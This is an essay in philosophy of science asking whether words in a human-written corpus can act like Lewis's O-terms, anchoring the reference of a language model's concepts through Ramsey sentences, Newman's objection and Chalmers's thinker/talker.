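# Human-written text as the observational anchor for a language model's knowledge

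## Observation terms, Ramsey sentences and the proposal about text

In the philosophy of science, a theoretical term is a word such as "electron" or "gene" that gets its meaning from the theory that introduces it. An observation term is a word such as "blue" or "hard" that people understand without the theory's help. According to a view that goes back to the philosopher Frank Ramsey in 1929, asserting a theory means asserting that there are some things, whatever they may be, that stand in certain relations to each other and to what we can observe. Only the observation terms then connect the theory to the world.

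A large language model, the kind of program behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, seems to be in a similar position. It learns mostly from how words relate to each other in text that people wrote. So one can ask whether human writers' words do for a model what observation terms do for a theory.

### Old terms and new terms

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Theoretical Terms in Science* (2013) distinguishes two senses of "theoretical". In the first, a term is theoretical if it refers to something that nobody can observe. In the second, it is theoretical if the axioms of a theory determine its meaning, as Newton's laws do for "force". The first sense requires a boundary between what is observable and what is not, and nobody has drawn a sharp one. Rudolf Carnap counted a property as observable if people can perceive it without instruments or inference, but he granted that this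 is a matter of degree. Hilary Putnam added that observation words also apply to things too small to see, as colour words did to the corpuscles in Newton's theory of light.

David Lewis's *How to Define Theoretical Terms* (1970) avoids the problem by making the distinction relative to a particular theory. A T-term is a term that the theory introduces. An O-term is any other term, one that we already understood when the theory was introduced. *Psychophysical and Theoretical Identifications* (Lewis 1972) illustrates this with a detective who gathers everyone in the drawing room and announces that X, Y and Z conspired to murder Mr. Body, that Y set a time bomb in the attic, that X fired through the French windows, and so on. The listeners have never heard these names before and know X, Y and Z only from the story, but they understand every other word in it. If the story turns out to be true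 of Plum, Peacock and Mustard and of no other trio, the listeners must conclude that X is Plum, Y is Peacock and Z is Mustard.

Lewis's O-terms are "just any old terms", and he insists that the "O" does not stand for "observational". The detective's O-terms include "because", and would include some mathematical terms if he worked out the path of a bullet. We need only have come to understand an O-term somehow, which for Lewis does not require being able to analyse it.

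This matters for text because a corpus (the body of text on which developers train a language model) contains novels, manuals, arguments and gossip, not just reports of what people saw and heard. If only such reports could anchor a theory, most of a corpus would be useless as an anchor. On Lewis's wider use, "because", "inside" and "three" could serve as anchoring terms alongside "fever".

### Building a Ramsey sentence

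Suppose a village doctor with no microscope proposes a theory of two sentences, with one new word in it:

1. A morb passes into every villager who drinks from the mill well.
2. Every villager into whom a morb passes has a fever within three days.

Write D for "drinks from the mill well", P for "passes into", F for "has a fever within three days" and M for "is a morb". Let x range over villagers and y over things of any kind. Joined by "and", the two sentences become

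∀x (Dx → ∃y (My ∧ Pyx)) ∧ ∀x ∀y ((My ∧ Pyx) → Fx)

Logicians abbreviate this as Θ(O, T), where Θ is the whole theory, O is the list of its O-terms (here D, P and F) and T is the list of its T-terms (here only M).

The next step is to put a variable, X, wherever M stood. The result, Θ(O, X), is no longer a claim. Like "it is tall" with nothing for "it" to refer to, it is neither true nor false. The last step turns it back into a claim by putting "there is a kind of thing X such that" in front:

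∃X Θ(O, X)

This is the Ramsey sentence of the doctor's theory. It means that there is some kind of thing such that a thing of that kind passes into every villager who drinks from the mill well, and every villager whom such a thing enters has a fever within three days. The sentence no longer contains the word "morb". Any kind of thing that makes the sentence true when put in place of X is a realizer of the theory.

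Removing the word "morb" loses very little. The original theory and the Ramsey sentence both imply that everyone who drinks from the mill well has a fever within three days. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes, any theory has exactly the same consequences in the O-vocabulary as its Ramsey sentence. But the doctor can no longer talk about morbs one sentence at a time. Ramsey compared a theory to a story that begins "Once upon a time", whose separate sentences have no complete meaning outside it. If the doctor later adds that boiling kills morbs, the addition has to go inside the scope of the same "there is".

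The doctor also needs the sentence about boiling, because without it the well water fits the description as well as any germ does. The water passes into everyone who drinks it, and if the theory is true, everyone who drinks it gets the fever. On Lewis's account, a T-term names the only realizer of its theory, and it names nothing if there are two. "Morb" would then name nothing, even if the well were full of bacteria. The sentence about boiling rules out the water, because water can't be killed.

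Most theories introduce several interdependent T-terms at once. Butterfield and Gomes (2020) use the stock example of everyday psychology in *Functionalism as a Species of Reduction*. Someone who believes that it is raining will pick up an umbrella only if they also want to stay dry, so we can't describe what the belief does without mentioning a desire. The Ramsey sentence handles this by giving each T-term its own variable and putting all the "there is" phrases together at the front.

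One of the doctor's O-terms, "passes into", relates visible villagers to invisible morbs. Philosophers call such a term a mixed predicate. The doctor understands it from food, drink and splinters, and uses it in the same sense for morbs. Lewis wrote in 1970 that mixed terms are everywhere in science, and that there is no reason to think they lose their usual meaning when applied to things that only a theory mentions.

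### Newman's objection

The doctor's Ramsey sentence keeps three words fixed. In *Mr. Russell's "Causal Theory of Perception"* (1928), the mathematician Max Newman showed what follows if no words are fixed. He was criticizing Bertrand Russell, who had argued in *The Analysis of Matter* (1927) that we know the qualities of our own perceptions, but only the structure of whatever lies beyond them. Newman took this to mean that we can say of the external world only that there is some relation R with respect to which it has a certain structure. Two systems have the same structure if we can pair off their members so that related members of one always go with related members of the other. For example, a diagram of dots and lines can have the same structure as a group of people, some of whom know each other.

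The derivation is short.

1. Let S be any structure with n places, in the form of a list of which places have a link between them.
2. Take any n things whatever, and assign one to each place.
3. Let R be the relation that holds between two of these things exactly when S has a link between their places.
4. R exists, because on Russell's own definition a relation is just the class of the pairs that stand in it. So these n things have structure S with respect to R.

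The argument uses only one fact about the things, which is how many there are. The claim "There is a relation with respect to which the world has structure S" is therefore true of any world with the right number of things, so we can learn only that number from it.

If we also replace D, P and F in the doctor's theory with variables, nothing about wells or fevers is left, and the formula is true of a kitchen. D can stand for "is a spoon in the drawer", P for "is the same thing as", F for "is a piece of cutlery" and X for "is a spoon". The formula is then true because every spoon in the drawer is the same thing as some spoon, and whatever is the same thing as a spoon is a piece of cutlery.

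Newman considered the objection that R is merely a list of pairs, whereas Russell meant real relations. His example has four things named a, α, β and γ, and the structure to match links the first to each of the others, with no other links. The relation defined by listing those three pairs is "fictitious", meaning that its only property is that it holds between those pairs. But "has a name from a different alphabet" holds between the same things, and it is a real relation, though a trivial one. A defender of Russell must then appeal to "important" relations, but we cannot compare the importance of relations if we know only which things they hold between. Newman concluded that we must directly know at least one relation among unperceived events, and he suggested causal proximity.

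Russell conceded the point in a letter that *Well-Ordering in the Russell–Newman Controversy* (Landini 2018) dates to 24 April 1928. Landini also thinks that a crucial "not" is missing from the printed text. According to *Everything you always wanted to know about structural realism* (Frigg and Votsis 2011), Russell accepted the consequence but replied that he had in effect been assuming more than structure, for instance that perceptions are continuous in space and time with their causes.

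Frigg and Votsis point out that neither man wrote in terms of Ramsey sentences. Later writers who applied the argument to Ramsey sentences have sometimes overstated it. Ketland (2013), in *The Newman Objection to Ramsey Sentence Structuralism*, stresses that a Ramsey sentence with its O-terms intact makes a stronger claim than one about how many objects there are. The 1928 argument is fatal only when every term is a variable. It shows that some terms in a theory, or in anything like a theory, must get their meaning from outside the structure.

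### What a language model gets from text

Developers start by cutting a corpus into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and giving each distinct token a number. Given a run of tokens, the model computes the probability that each token in its vocabulary comes next. A training program then looks up the token that the human writer put next. If the model gave that token probability p, the program adjusts the model's parameters, which are billions of numbers, to reduce −log p, making the token a little more probable next time. The program repeats this over trillions of tokens. After "She drank from the well, and by Thursday she had a", the model should give "fever" a higher probability than "violin", and predicting well across a whole corpus takes a great deal of information about how wells, water and illness go together in what people write. Developers usually go on to train the model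 on instructions and feedback, and many models now take images too, but the model with text alone is the hard case.

The model never observes a fever in this process. Its evidence about the word "fever" is the words that appear around it, which is why a model's knowledge looks relational. *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?* (2026) compares text to a codebook. A model can recover from the text which entries are similar and how they combine, but the text does not contain what the entries stand for. The paper refers to cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad's example of a learner whose only resource is a Chinese-to-Chinese dictionary. *Language Models Model Language* (2025) does not consider this a problem. It treats language as a self-contained universe of texts and argues that relations within text are nearly always enough to infer meaning, and that it is a mistake to ask for a foundation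 in the physical world.

The relations can be rich. The survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes work by Abdou and colleagues, who found that text-only models arrange colour words in a way that lines up with human colour perception. It also reports that GPT-4 decoded a simple code correctly in 51% of cases when the answer was a likely sentence, but in only 13% when it was an unlikely one. Some of what looks like a grasp of a rule is therefore sensitivity to what people tend to write. Still, it doesn't follow that a model can represent only strings. *You Can't Fight in Here! This is BBS!* (2026) points out that people learn language from sound, and nobody concludes that they can represent only acoustic patterns.

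According to *The Representational Alignment Hypothesis* (2026), a model's words have their meanings because patterns of co-occurrence among words are related to patterns of co-occurrence among things. If any relation among things may supply the matching pattern, then by Newman's argument any large enough collection of things will provide a match. The hypothesis avoids this problem if co-occurrence among things is one definite relation, as is presumably intended, but then something other than the pattern has picked out that relation and those things. The colour result is impressive because we already know which words are the colour words and which experiences they go with.

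### Pure thinkers and thinker/talkers

The people who wrote the text might be what picks them out. Chalmers (2023) states this idea most clearly in *Does Thought Require Sensory Grounding?*, which begins with a being that can think but has never had any senses, or even mental images. This being, which he calls a pure thinker, could do arithmetic and logic, and he sees no obstacle to its having the concepts of object, part, cause, law and truth. It could therefore form hypotheses about the world outside it. Chalmers gives the example of the hypothesis that there are quantities q, r and s which stand in such-and-such lawful relations.

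That is effectively a Ramsey sentence, with q, r and s as the variables. It avoids the emptiness Newman criticized because "lawful" keeps its meaning, much as Newman required of one relation. But it doesn't identify the quantities, since the pure thinker's hypothesis would be the same if mass and some other quantity had swapped places in the laws. Chalmers also thinks a pure thinker couldn't have the ordinary concept of Barack Obama or of water, because that arguably requires some causal connection to the man or the substance. At best, it could have a description that happens to fit.

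A pure thinker/talker is the same being with language as input and output, but no other sense. It receives sentences such as "Obama is from Hawaii", starts to use the name, and can then think about Obama, much as we think about people we have only read about. The explanation, in the spirit of causal theories of reference, is that Obama is among the causes of people's use of "Obama", so the linguistic community links the thinker to him. Chalmers adds a variant of a thought experiment by Putnam. Of two physically identical thinker/talkers, one lives on Earth and the other on a planet where people use "water" for a different liquid, XYZ. The first uses "water" to refer to H2O and the second uses it to refer to XYZ. The two are internally identical, including in structure, so the difference in reference comes entirely from the people around them.

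A thinker/talker would still possess some concepts only in part. Chalmers lists sensory concepts such as red, painful and loud, concepts of bodily action such as walking and dancing, and arguably spatial concepts. He compares the case to Mary, the imaginary scientist who knows every physical fact about colour but has spent her life in a black-and-white room. A thinker/talker could use "red" knowledgeably by deferring to speakers who see, without having their understanding of it.

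"Blue" and "hard" are typical observation terms for Carnap, but they are the kind of word that a thinker/talker grasps least well. It would understand "because" and "two" better. If an O-term had to be a word that the model itself fully understands, the classic observation words would make the worst anchors. But they may serve as well as any other words if an O-term only has to refer.

Chalmers calls his case a brisk overview and leaves open whether language models think or understand. He claims that lacking senses does not by itself prevent them from doing so.

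### The proposal in four premises

Nobody seems to have published the whole proposal in one place, so the version below is a reconstruction. It takes the treatment of new terms from Ramsey and Lewis, the need for something fixed from Newman, and the link through a community of speakers from Chalmers.

1. Some words in a corpus can play the part of O-terms, because human use fixed what they refer to before any training began. These are the anchored words.
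2. A model holds something enough like a theory, that is, a body of connected commitments in which anchored words occur together with terms whose reference is still open.
3. Anchored words keep their human reference when they turn up in the model's output. This is inherited reference.
4. With the anchored words held fixed, the relations in the model's theory settle what the remaining terms refer to, or at least cut the candidates down to a few.

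If all four are true, a model's knowledge is about the same world as the knowledge of the people who wrote its corpus. This would matter most for inferred concepts, which are distinctions a model draws or quantities it tracks that its corpus has no word for. Like "morb", such a concept could have a definite reference through its relations to words that already have one.

A theory can have theoretical terms without a list of axioms. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy finds such terms in evolutionary biology, "homology" among them, so the second premise is less shaky than a model's lack of axioms may make it look. A more serious problem for the analogy is the tension between the first premise and the third. Lewis's theorist understands the O-terms before coining the T-terms, as the village doctor knew what a fever was long before anyone spoke of morbs. A model learns "fever" and "morb"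 in the same way, through the same training. So "old" in the first premise has to mean old for people, and inherited reference has to take the place of the doctor's own understanding. Anyone who thinks that the holder of a theory must understand its O-terms will reject the analogy here. The best available reply is Chalmers's, that partial understanding and deference to other speakers are enough for reference.

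The fourth premise can fail even if the other three hold, as the well water example shows. Lewis expected trouble of this kind for anyone who tried to interpret theoretical terms with an observation language alone, and said he would not be surprised if they found too many realizers. A corpus contains far more than an observation language, because people write "causes", "inside" and "is part of" on nearly every page. The fourth premise probably depends more on those words than on the names of colours, and it requires that they keep their meaning when they connect a familiar thing to one that nobody has named.

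## Which parts of a text corpus could serve as observation terms

The proposal needs some of the words in a corpus to play the part of O-terms. Whether any of them can depends on what O-terms are for. Philosophers have traditionally expected three things of them:

1. People understand O-terms independently of the theory, so someone who rejects the theory still knows what they mean.
2. Sentences made from O-terms state the evidence for and against the theory.
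3. People can check those sentences without first deciding whether the theory is true.

The logical empiricists, philosophers most active between the 1920s and the 1950s, wanted observation terms to meet all three conditions. They hoped to explain why the best science deserves more trust than propaganda and quackery. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Theory and Observation in Science* (2009), they thought that only sentences can logically support or contradict other sentences, so scientists must test a theory against reports of their observations, not the observations themselves. If they were right, a corpus is not at a disadvantage merely because it contains only reports. Lewis's O-terms, but not theirs, have to meet only the first condition, since any term we already understand will do.

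Three things in a corpus might serve as observation terms. One is the bare fact that a particular string of characters occurred. Another is the vocabulary people learn through their senses, such as "red" and "hot". The broadest is every word with a settled use, including "because", "Tuesday" and "mortgage".

### One sentence as three kinds of evidence

A corpus might contain the sentence "The litmus paper turned red." Litmus is a dye that turns red in acid and blue in alkali. The choice of observation terms determines what this sentence is evidence of and how much of it is already theory.

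| O-terms | Evidence | Theory |
|---|---|---|
| Names of strings | These words occurred in this order in some document | Everything else, including the existence of paper |
| Perception words | Something turned red | It was litmus, and the liquid was an acid |
| All words with a settled use | The litmus paper turned red | Whatever goes beyond the words people already have, such as a new explanation that introduces a new term |

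Two theories could therefore contain the same sentence and rest on different evidence.

### Strings

A text-only model receives just strings, encoded as numbers that stand for tokens. Names of strings work very well as observation terms because anyone can tell whether "red" comes after "turned" without knowing chemistry or even English. Training checks each prediction immediately against the actual next token.

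The resulting theory, however, is about text. It might include the rule that "red" is more probable after "the litmus paper turned" if "acid" occurs earlier in the document. This rule mentions the word "red" without using it to describe anything, and it could be true even if nothing had ever been red. The theory is about the world only if we add a hypothesis about what produced the text, such as that somebody dipped a strip of paper in vinegar, watched it and wrote down the result.

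That hypothesis is reasonable, but it leaves open which of a word's causes the word refers to. The causes of this occurrence of "red" include the colour of the paper, the light in the room, the writer's memory, the keys pressed and the school where the writer learned to spell. Of these, English speakers use "red" only for the colour of the paper, but that is a fact about how people use the word and isn't part of the fact that the string occurred.

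Strings are also odd evidence for chemistry. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a distinction that James Bogen and James Woodward drew in 1988 between data, which are individual records, and phenomena, which are the stable facts that scientists infer from them. The fact that lead melts at about 327.5°C is a phenomenon. When Bernard Katz recorded electrical activity in nerve fibres, his data also reflected the nerve's deterioration and his teacher A. V. Hill's heavy footsteps on the stairs. Scientists don't expect a theory of nerves to predict the footsteps. But next-token training penalises a model for every token it predicts badly, including misprints and a writer's choice of "went pink" over "turned red", so a theory with strings as its evidence has to account for writers' habits as well as how acids behave.

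Roitblat (2024), in *An Essay Concerning Machine Understanding*, argues that there is more to meaning than strings. If a word's meaning were just the pattern of words around it, anything a model produced that fit the pattern would be correct by definition, and nothing it produced could be true or false. In Roitblat's example, a team struggles through three quarters of a game and by the end "had won" or "had lost", two phrases with opposite meanings in the same context. A larger corpus would separate the two words, but readers who notice that a fluent sentence is false must still know something besides the distribution of words.

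One partial answer to this is to treat the world as a hypothesis about where the text came from, since that hypothesis can be true or false. But the hypothesis contains words like "paper" and "vinegar", so stating it requires observation terms other than the names of strings.

### What people learn by looking

When someone reports that litmus paper is red, "red" ordinarily describes the paper. Some empiricists thought that a colour report really describes the observer's experience, since that is all the observer can be certain of. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy objects that if a report describes only how a litmus test looked to one person, nobody else can tell whether they would use the same words for that experience. Carl Hempel therefore proposed that observation sentences report public facts about physical objects, such as a pointer's position on a dial or a change of colour in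 a test substance.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Willard Van Orman Quine* sets out Quine's two criteria for observation sentences. First, a sentence is an observation sentence for one person if that person is disposed to assent to it when, and only when, they are receiving the right kind of sensory stimulation, whatever else they know. "It's warm in here" meets this criterion, but "There's milk in the refrigerator" does not, because unless you are looking into the refrigerator, your answer depends on what you remember. Second, the sentence must meet the first criterion for members of the community generally, and the occasions that lead one of them to assent must lead the others to assent too.

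Quine also had to explain what makes two stimulations the same kind. He counted them as similar, roughly, if they tend to lead to the same response, a behavioural definition that makes no reference to conscious experience. Physical resemblance isn't enough, because a driver's sensory input can be almost identical whether the traffic light is red or green.

Lacking an inner life therefore isn't enough to make a language model fail Quine's test. A text-only model fails because its answers don't respond to its surroundings. It may answer "yes" to "Is it warm in here?", but the answer depends on the preceding text and the model's trained parameters, so heating the room doesn't change it. For the model, every sentence about the world outside its input is like the sentence about the milk. The sentences that come closest to passing are about the input itself, such as "The word 'litmus' occurs in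 this prompt", so any observation sentences that belong to the model itself would again be about strings.

*Large Language Models and the Rationalist-Empiricist Debate* (King, 2024) emphasises that people's language is grounded in sensory experience, while language models' output is not. King also notes that children hear about 10 million tokens a year, while a model trains on around 300 billion or more, and concludes that what a model can learn tells us little about how people learn. This seems right about learning, but it leaves open whether a word that a model learned differently from people still refers to the same thing as when people use it.

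Writing an observation down causes a further loss, which affects human readers as well. A chemist at the bench who says "It's turning red" utters an observation sentence, because a colleague can look and agree or disagree. "The litmus paper turned red", written in a notebook, is not an observation sentence, because the moment has passed and a reader who accepts it is trusting the writer. A corpus therefore contains very few sentences that its readers could treat as observation sentences in Quine's sense. Instead, it records verdicts that people gave when they were in a position to look, in words they had learned on such occasions. Those words may well have a meaning that doesn't depend on the theory, and they may state evidence, but a text-only model can check them only against more text.

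### Whether any words are free of theory

Several philosophers have argued that perception words don't meet even the first condition. Norwood Russell Hanson called seeing "theory-laden" in 1958. In his best-known example, Tycho Brahe, who thought the sun went round the earth, watches the dawn with Johannes Kepler, who thought the earth went round the sun. Hanson held that they literally see different things. *Disambiguating the Theory-Dependence of Observation thesis (TDOT)* (2011) quotes Hanson as writing that prior knowledge of a thing shapes our observation of it, and Thomas Kuhn as writing that what people see depends partly on what earlier experience has taught them to see. Paul Feyerabend went further, holding that all terms are theoretical. Wilfrid Sellars had argued in 1956 that even using "looks green" takes some knowledge. In his example, a shop assistant who sells ties under electric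 light has to learn that a tie that looks green indoors may be blue outside.

Some of these claims are about what people see, and others are about what words mean. Meaning matters for anchoring because "red" couldn't connect a theory to the world if it got its meaning from that theory.

Lewis himself gave a good example of the problem in *Naming the Colours* (1997), which treats "red" as a term of a theory made up of the tacit beliefs about colour that we all share. In that theory, red is the surface property that typically causes experience of red in people who look at it, and experience of red is the inner state that red things typically cause. Each definition relies on the other. The usual fix is a Ramsey sentence, which here reduces the theory to the claim that some surface property typically causes some inner state. But green and the experience of green also fit that description, and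 so does every other such pair. Adding more colour words makes the problem worse, since three words can be assigned to ten pairs in 10 × 9 × 8 = 720 ways without using a pair twice.

Lewis's first remedy is to add examples. Blood is red, well-watered leaves are green, and once we have identified a few colours we can place others between them, as when we call orange a reddish yellow. He was not fully satisfied with this, because the examples that everybody knows might one day disappear while people went on talking about colour. But he notes that even a blind man could use such examples, though he couldn't imagine the colours or identify samples by eye. A text-only model is in a similar position, except that it has to learn "blood" from text as well. A corpus contains many ordinary sentences like "Blood is red". This sentence identifies red by way of blood, whereas we would expect the reverse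 if colour words were the foundation for all the others.

This rules out O-terms only if they must be free of every theory. On Lewis's wider use, they only have to be older than the theory in question. "Litmus" depends on some chemistry, but not on whatever new theory a chemist wants to test with it. In *Observation*, Kosso (1998) similarly suggests that all observation used as evidence may depend on background theories, as long as it doesn't depend on the one under test. On Joseph Sneed's more exact version, described in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a term is theoretical with respect to a theory if every method of finding out what it applies to relies on some axiom of that theory. "Force" is theoretical with respect to mechanics because we can't measure a force without using some law of mechanics. "Distance" is not, because we can measure a distance without one.

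Someone who doubts a particular term can often retreat to a description that doesn't use it. John Norton's *Terminal obsession* calls this winding back, and argues that it can remove the influence of any given theoretical term. Someone who doubts that the paper was litmus, for instance, may still accept that a blue strip turned red. The retreat may never reach a report that is free of all theory. Even strings are not, since developers choose which documents to include and how to cut them into tokens. But many philosophers of science no longer find this alarming. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy asks what harm the theoretical assumptions behind a result do if they are correct.

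Lewis's wider notion therefore escapes the objection, but only for a theory of limited size. Words with a settled use can serve as O-terms for a particular addition to what a model has learned, such as one inferred concept. They can't do so for everything it has learned at once, because no words would then be older than the theory, except in the sense that people used them first. *Lewis on meaning and fundamental O-terms* reaches the same point by considering human language. However few basic O-terms we start with, we still have to ask how they get their meaning, and Lewis's answer is that people use them in a certain way.

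An old word can also presuppose a false theory, and so may not refer to anything. Quine's *Replies* (1968) describes an imaginary superstitious community where people learn "demonic possession" as an observation term, with epileptic fits as the standard examples. Someone who later learns the theory about demons, and learns that it is false, may stop applying the term to the fits that first gave it a meaning. A corpus that includes old chronicles and modern medical texts will contain both uses.

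### Sentences as evidence for people who weren't there

Words with a settled use meet the first condition, at least for a limited theory, but it is less obvious that they meet the second. "The litmus paper turned red" was evidence for the chemist who saw it, but it may not be evidence for a reader, let alone for a language model. Patrick Maher argued in 1996 that a proposition we know to be true is evidence only if our knowledge of it is based directly on experience.

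Gomes and Shyam (2024), in *On eavesdropping octopuses and stochastic parrots*, reject this requirement. They follow the philosopher Alexander Bird, for whom evidence is any knowledge that someone uses in a successful inference to further knowledge. Kepler inferred from Tycho's observations that planets move in ellipses, and Newton inferred his law of force from Kepler's conclusion. On Maher's view, Kepler's conclusion was not part of Newton's evidence, which is hard to believe. People can also forget the experience through which they learned a fact, such as the melting point of lead, and still reason from it.

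By Bird's standard, a textbook sentence can be evidence for a reader who has never seen litmus. But the sentence must also express knowledge, which requires that it be true and that the reader acquired it reliably, and these conditions are hard for a corpus to meet.

Quine thought that, for sentences other than observation sentences, conflicting translations could fit all the possible evidence equally well, and that there would then be no fact about which is correct. If he was right, most of the words in a corpus were never firmly anchored, even for their writers. The proposal about text has to set this objection aside, as anyone who thinks that "mortgage" has a definite meaning in English already does.

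### Errors, disagreement and Sherlock Holmes

A corpus is testimony, and plenty of it is wrong, but a word can be anchored even when it occurs in a false sentence. "Marie Curie was born in Paris" is false because Marie Curie was born in Warsaw. If the name referred to nobody, or to another woman who did come from Paris, the sentence would not be a mistake about Curie. It can mislead a reader about her only because "Marie Curie", "born" and "Paris" refer to what they usually refer to.

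The same is true of honest errors in the laboratory. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a dispute between Ernest Rutherford and Hans Pettersson over whether certain elements, including silicon, give off charged particles under bombardment. Pettersson's assistants reported seeing flashes on a screen, while Rutherford's saw none. James Chadwick visited Pettersson's laboratory and, without telling the assistants, alternated normal conditions with ones in which no particles could reach the screen. They reported flashes at nearly the same rate in both. Their reports were worthless as evidence, but the word "flash" kept its usual meaning, which is why Chadwick could show that the reports were wrong.

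Falsehood does more damage to a term that depends on a theory for its reference. Suppose one villager drank from the mill well and stayed healthy. Then the doctor's two sentences can't both be true, whatever morbs are, so nothing realizes the theory and, strictly speaking, "morb" names nothing. *How to Define Theoretical Terms* takes this view of "phlogiston", the name for a substance that chemists once thought burning things gave off. But it makes an allowance for theories that are nearly right. A slightly weaker theory, on which most people with morbs in them fall ill, might be true of the bacteria in the well, and we could use that theory to define "morb" instead. So the sentences that connect anchored words to a new term need to be true or close to it, while the anchored words themselves only need to refer.

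Disagreement about facts is harmless to anchored words for the same reason. Two people who disagree about Curie's birthplace must both be talking about her. Disagreement about use is more serious. British and American writers use "football" for different games, so the word has no single reference across a corpus that includes both. The examples that fix a word's meaning can also be local. Lewis points out that "Red is the colour of pillar boxes" works in England, but that the pillar boxes in Ballybunion, in Ireland, are green. A model has to infer a writer's community from the surrounding text. The proposal depends on writers having a common use of words, though it can tolerate a great many mistakes in a corpus.

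In fiction, a name may never have referred to anyone. In "Sherlock Holmes lived in Baker Street", "Baker Street" refers to a street in London and "lived" has its usual meaning, but there was no such detective for "Sherlock Holmes" to refer to. Some philosophers think the name refers to a fictional character, an abstract thing that Arthur Conan Doyle created, but an abstract thing can't live on a street. The sentence is true only in the stories. Most of its words could serve as O-terms, but "Sherlock Holmes" could not.

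It matters whether a writer meant to describe the world, and the form of a sentence doesn't reveal this. "Sherlock Holmes lived in Baker Street" has the same form as "Charles Dickens lived in Doughty Street", which is true. If we treat "Holmes" as a T-term, with the stories as its theory, the name correctly refers to nothing, because nothing realizes the theory. But if by coincidence a real detective, and nobody else, had done everything in the stories, Lewis's rule for T-terms would make him Holmes. Saul Kripke argued that he wouldn't be, because Conan Doyle wasn't writing about him.

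Perception words don't help to sort fact from fiction, because novels are full of them. When Sherlock Holmes first appears, he is demonstrating a chemical test for blood that turns the liquid a dull mahogany colour. The wording and colour vocabulary of this passage are just as good as those of the report about litmus. In practice, a model can tell the two apart by using the rest of the corpus, which includes library catalogues, biographies of Conan Doyle and frequent remarks that Holmes never existed. But it can do so only through words such as "novel", "invented" and "existed", which is a further reason to prefer the broad choice of O-terms to the narrow one.

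### Tool results, grades and images

The leading models of 2025 and 2026 don't learn from text alone. Many can use tools, which are other programs they call during a task. A search engine mostly returns more testimony, but a tool connected to a thermometer gives a reading that depends on the current temperature, whether or not anyone has written about it. Feyerabend argued that scientists could test a theory against the output of measuring equipment just as well as against human perceptions. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of Hermann von Helmholtz, who measured how fast impulses travel along a nerve. The times involved were too short for anyone to perceive, so he estimated them from how far an electric current moved a needle.

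An instrument reading can serve as evidence, and it lets a model check a claim without relying on an earlier writer. But the model receives the reading as a string, such as "38.4", which is evidence of a fever only if it is a patient's temperature in degrees Celsius. The words that give the number this meaning must already be anchored for the reading to add evidence.

Grades are further from being O-terms. Developers now train models on many tasks whose outcomes a program can score, such as whether code passes its tests or whether the answer to a mathematical problem is correct. Training then makes attempts like the high-scoring ones more probable. This is a real check that doesn't depend on what people happened to write. But a score is just a number, which doesn't identify which step of an attempt was wrong or connect any particular word to a particular thing. When a person does the grading,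 the score is another human verdict, like those in the corpus but less detailed.

Images come closest to serving as observation terms. A vision encoder turns a picture into lists of numbers, which the language model processes along with the tokens. A picture can give a model something like the disposition that Quine required, though it is not itself a term. Given a photograph of a strip of litmus paper, a model may answer "yes" to "Is it red?" when the strip is red and "no" when it is blue, regardless of which answer the text in its corpus made more likely.

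The accompanying words can still affect the answer. *Vision-Language Asymmetry in Bistable Image Captioning* (2026) tested a model on pictures that people can see in two ways, such as the drawing that looks like either a young woman or an old one, by prompting it either to say what it saw or to choose between the two interpretations. Features for both interpretations were present together in the vision encoder, and changing the prompt changed what the language model reported but not what the encoder represented. The paper interprets this as the theory-ladenness that Hanson and Kuhn described, located in the language part of the system. The result comes from one model and one training run of the method that identified the features, so it may not hold for others.

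Besides allowing checks, images can help teach a model words. Much of the training data consists of captioned pictures, and a caption can work like the lesson Lewis describes, in which he asks what magenta is and somebody makes a mark with a crayon and says "This is." A model trained on many such captions connects "red" to pictures as well as to other words. But the person who wrote the caption chose the word, so the model is still learning how people use it. Captioned pictures also help much more with "red" and "paper" than with "because" or "mortgage".

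## What counts as a language model's theory

We need a theory to write a Ramsey sentence. The village doctor's theory was a list of two sentences, but a language model has billions of parameters, none of which is an axiom. The proposal's second premise, that a model holds something enough like a theory, therefore depends on finding a substitute for the doctor's list. The candidates are the sentences the model reliably affirms, the probabilities it gives to strings, and the structure of its internal states, which are the lists of numbers it computes when using a context to make a prediction.

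| Substitute for the axioms | O-terms | T-terms |
|---|---|---|
| Affirmed sentences | Anchored words, such as "fever" | Words whose reference is still open, such as "morb" |
| Probabilities of strings | Names of strings, or the anchored words in them if we treat a probability as confidence in what a string says | Whatever we suppose produced the text, or the words whose reference is still open |
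| Internal states | The numbers that the model stores for anchored words | Patterns in the states, whether or not there is a word for them |

### Affirmed sentences

Affirmed sentences are the easiest to turn into a Ramsey sentence. We could ask a model many yes-or-no questions, keep the sentences it affirms nearly every time, join them with "and", and replace the words whose reference is open with variables.

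We wouldn't have to assume that the model believes what it affirms, since even a theory that everyone has given up has a Ramsey sentence. This helps because it is unclear how affirming relates to believing in a model. *Assertion and Belief* (2026) tested models on sentences like "It's raining, but I don't believe that it's raining", which could be true but which nobody can sensibly assert. The models ranked these sentences between coherent ones and outright contradictions, so they largely recognised the oddity, but not by reasoning about the speaker.

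Inconsistency is a more serious problem. Suppose a model affirms that boiling kills morbs and, when we reword the question, that it doesn't. Nothing fits both descriptions, so the Ramsey sentence has no realizer. Since all the T-terms share that sentence, every other new term loses its referent too. We can drop one of the two claims, but the choice affects what morbs could be. If we keep "Boiling kills morbs", they may be bacteria, whereas keeping the other claim rules out bacteria and makes the well water a candidate again.

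*Controlled Reformulation Testing for Logical Consistency in Large Language Models* (2026) measured how consistently models answer logic questions when the questions are systematically reworded. GPT-5.4, an OpenAI model that newer ones have replaced, was 86% consistent on propositional logic and 84% on conditional fallacies, but only 50% on nested negation. Reasoning before answering helped most with the negations and the fallacies, but it introduced a new kind of failure with quantifiers (words like "all" and "some"). The questions came from templates, so the rates in ordinary conversation may differ.

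What a model affirms also depends on the prompt. *Accumulating Context Changes the Beliefs of Language Models* (2025) defines a model's stated belief as an answer sampled from p(y | x), where x is the question, and a belief shift as the change in that distribution when further context c is added. The context may be an attempt to persuade the model or material it reads during a task. A model may affirm that Sherlock Holmes lives in Baker Street while writing a new Holmes story, and deny it while cataloguing a library. So either the model has a different theory in each context, or its theory contains only the sentences it affirms in all of them, which may be too few to define any new term.

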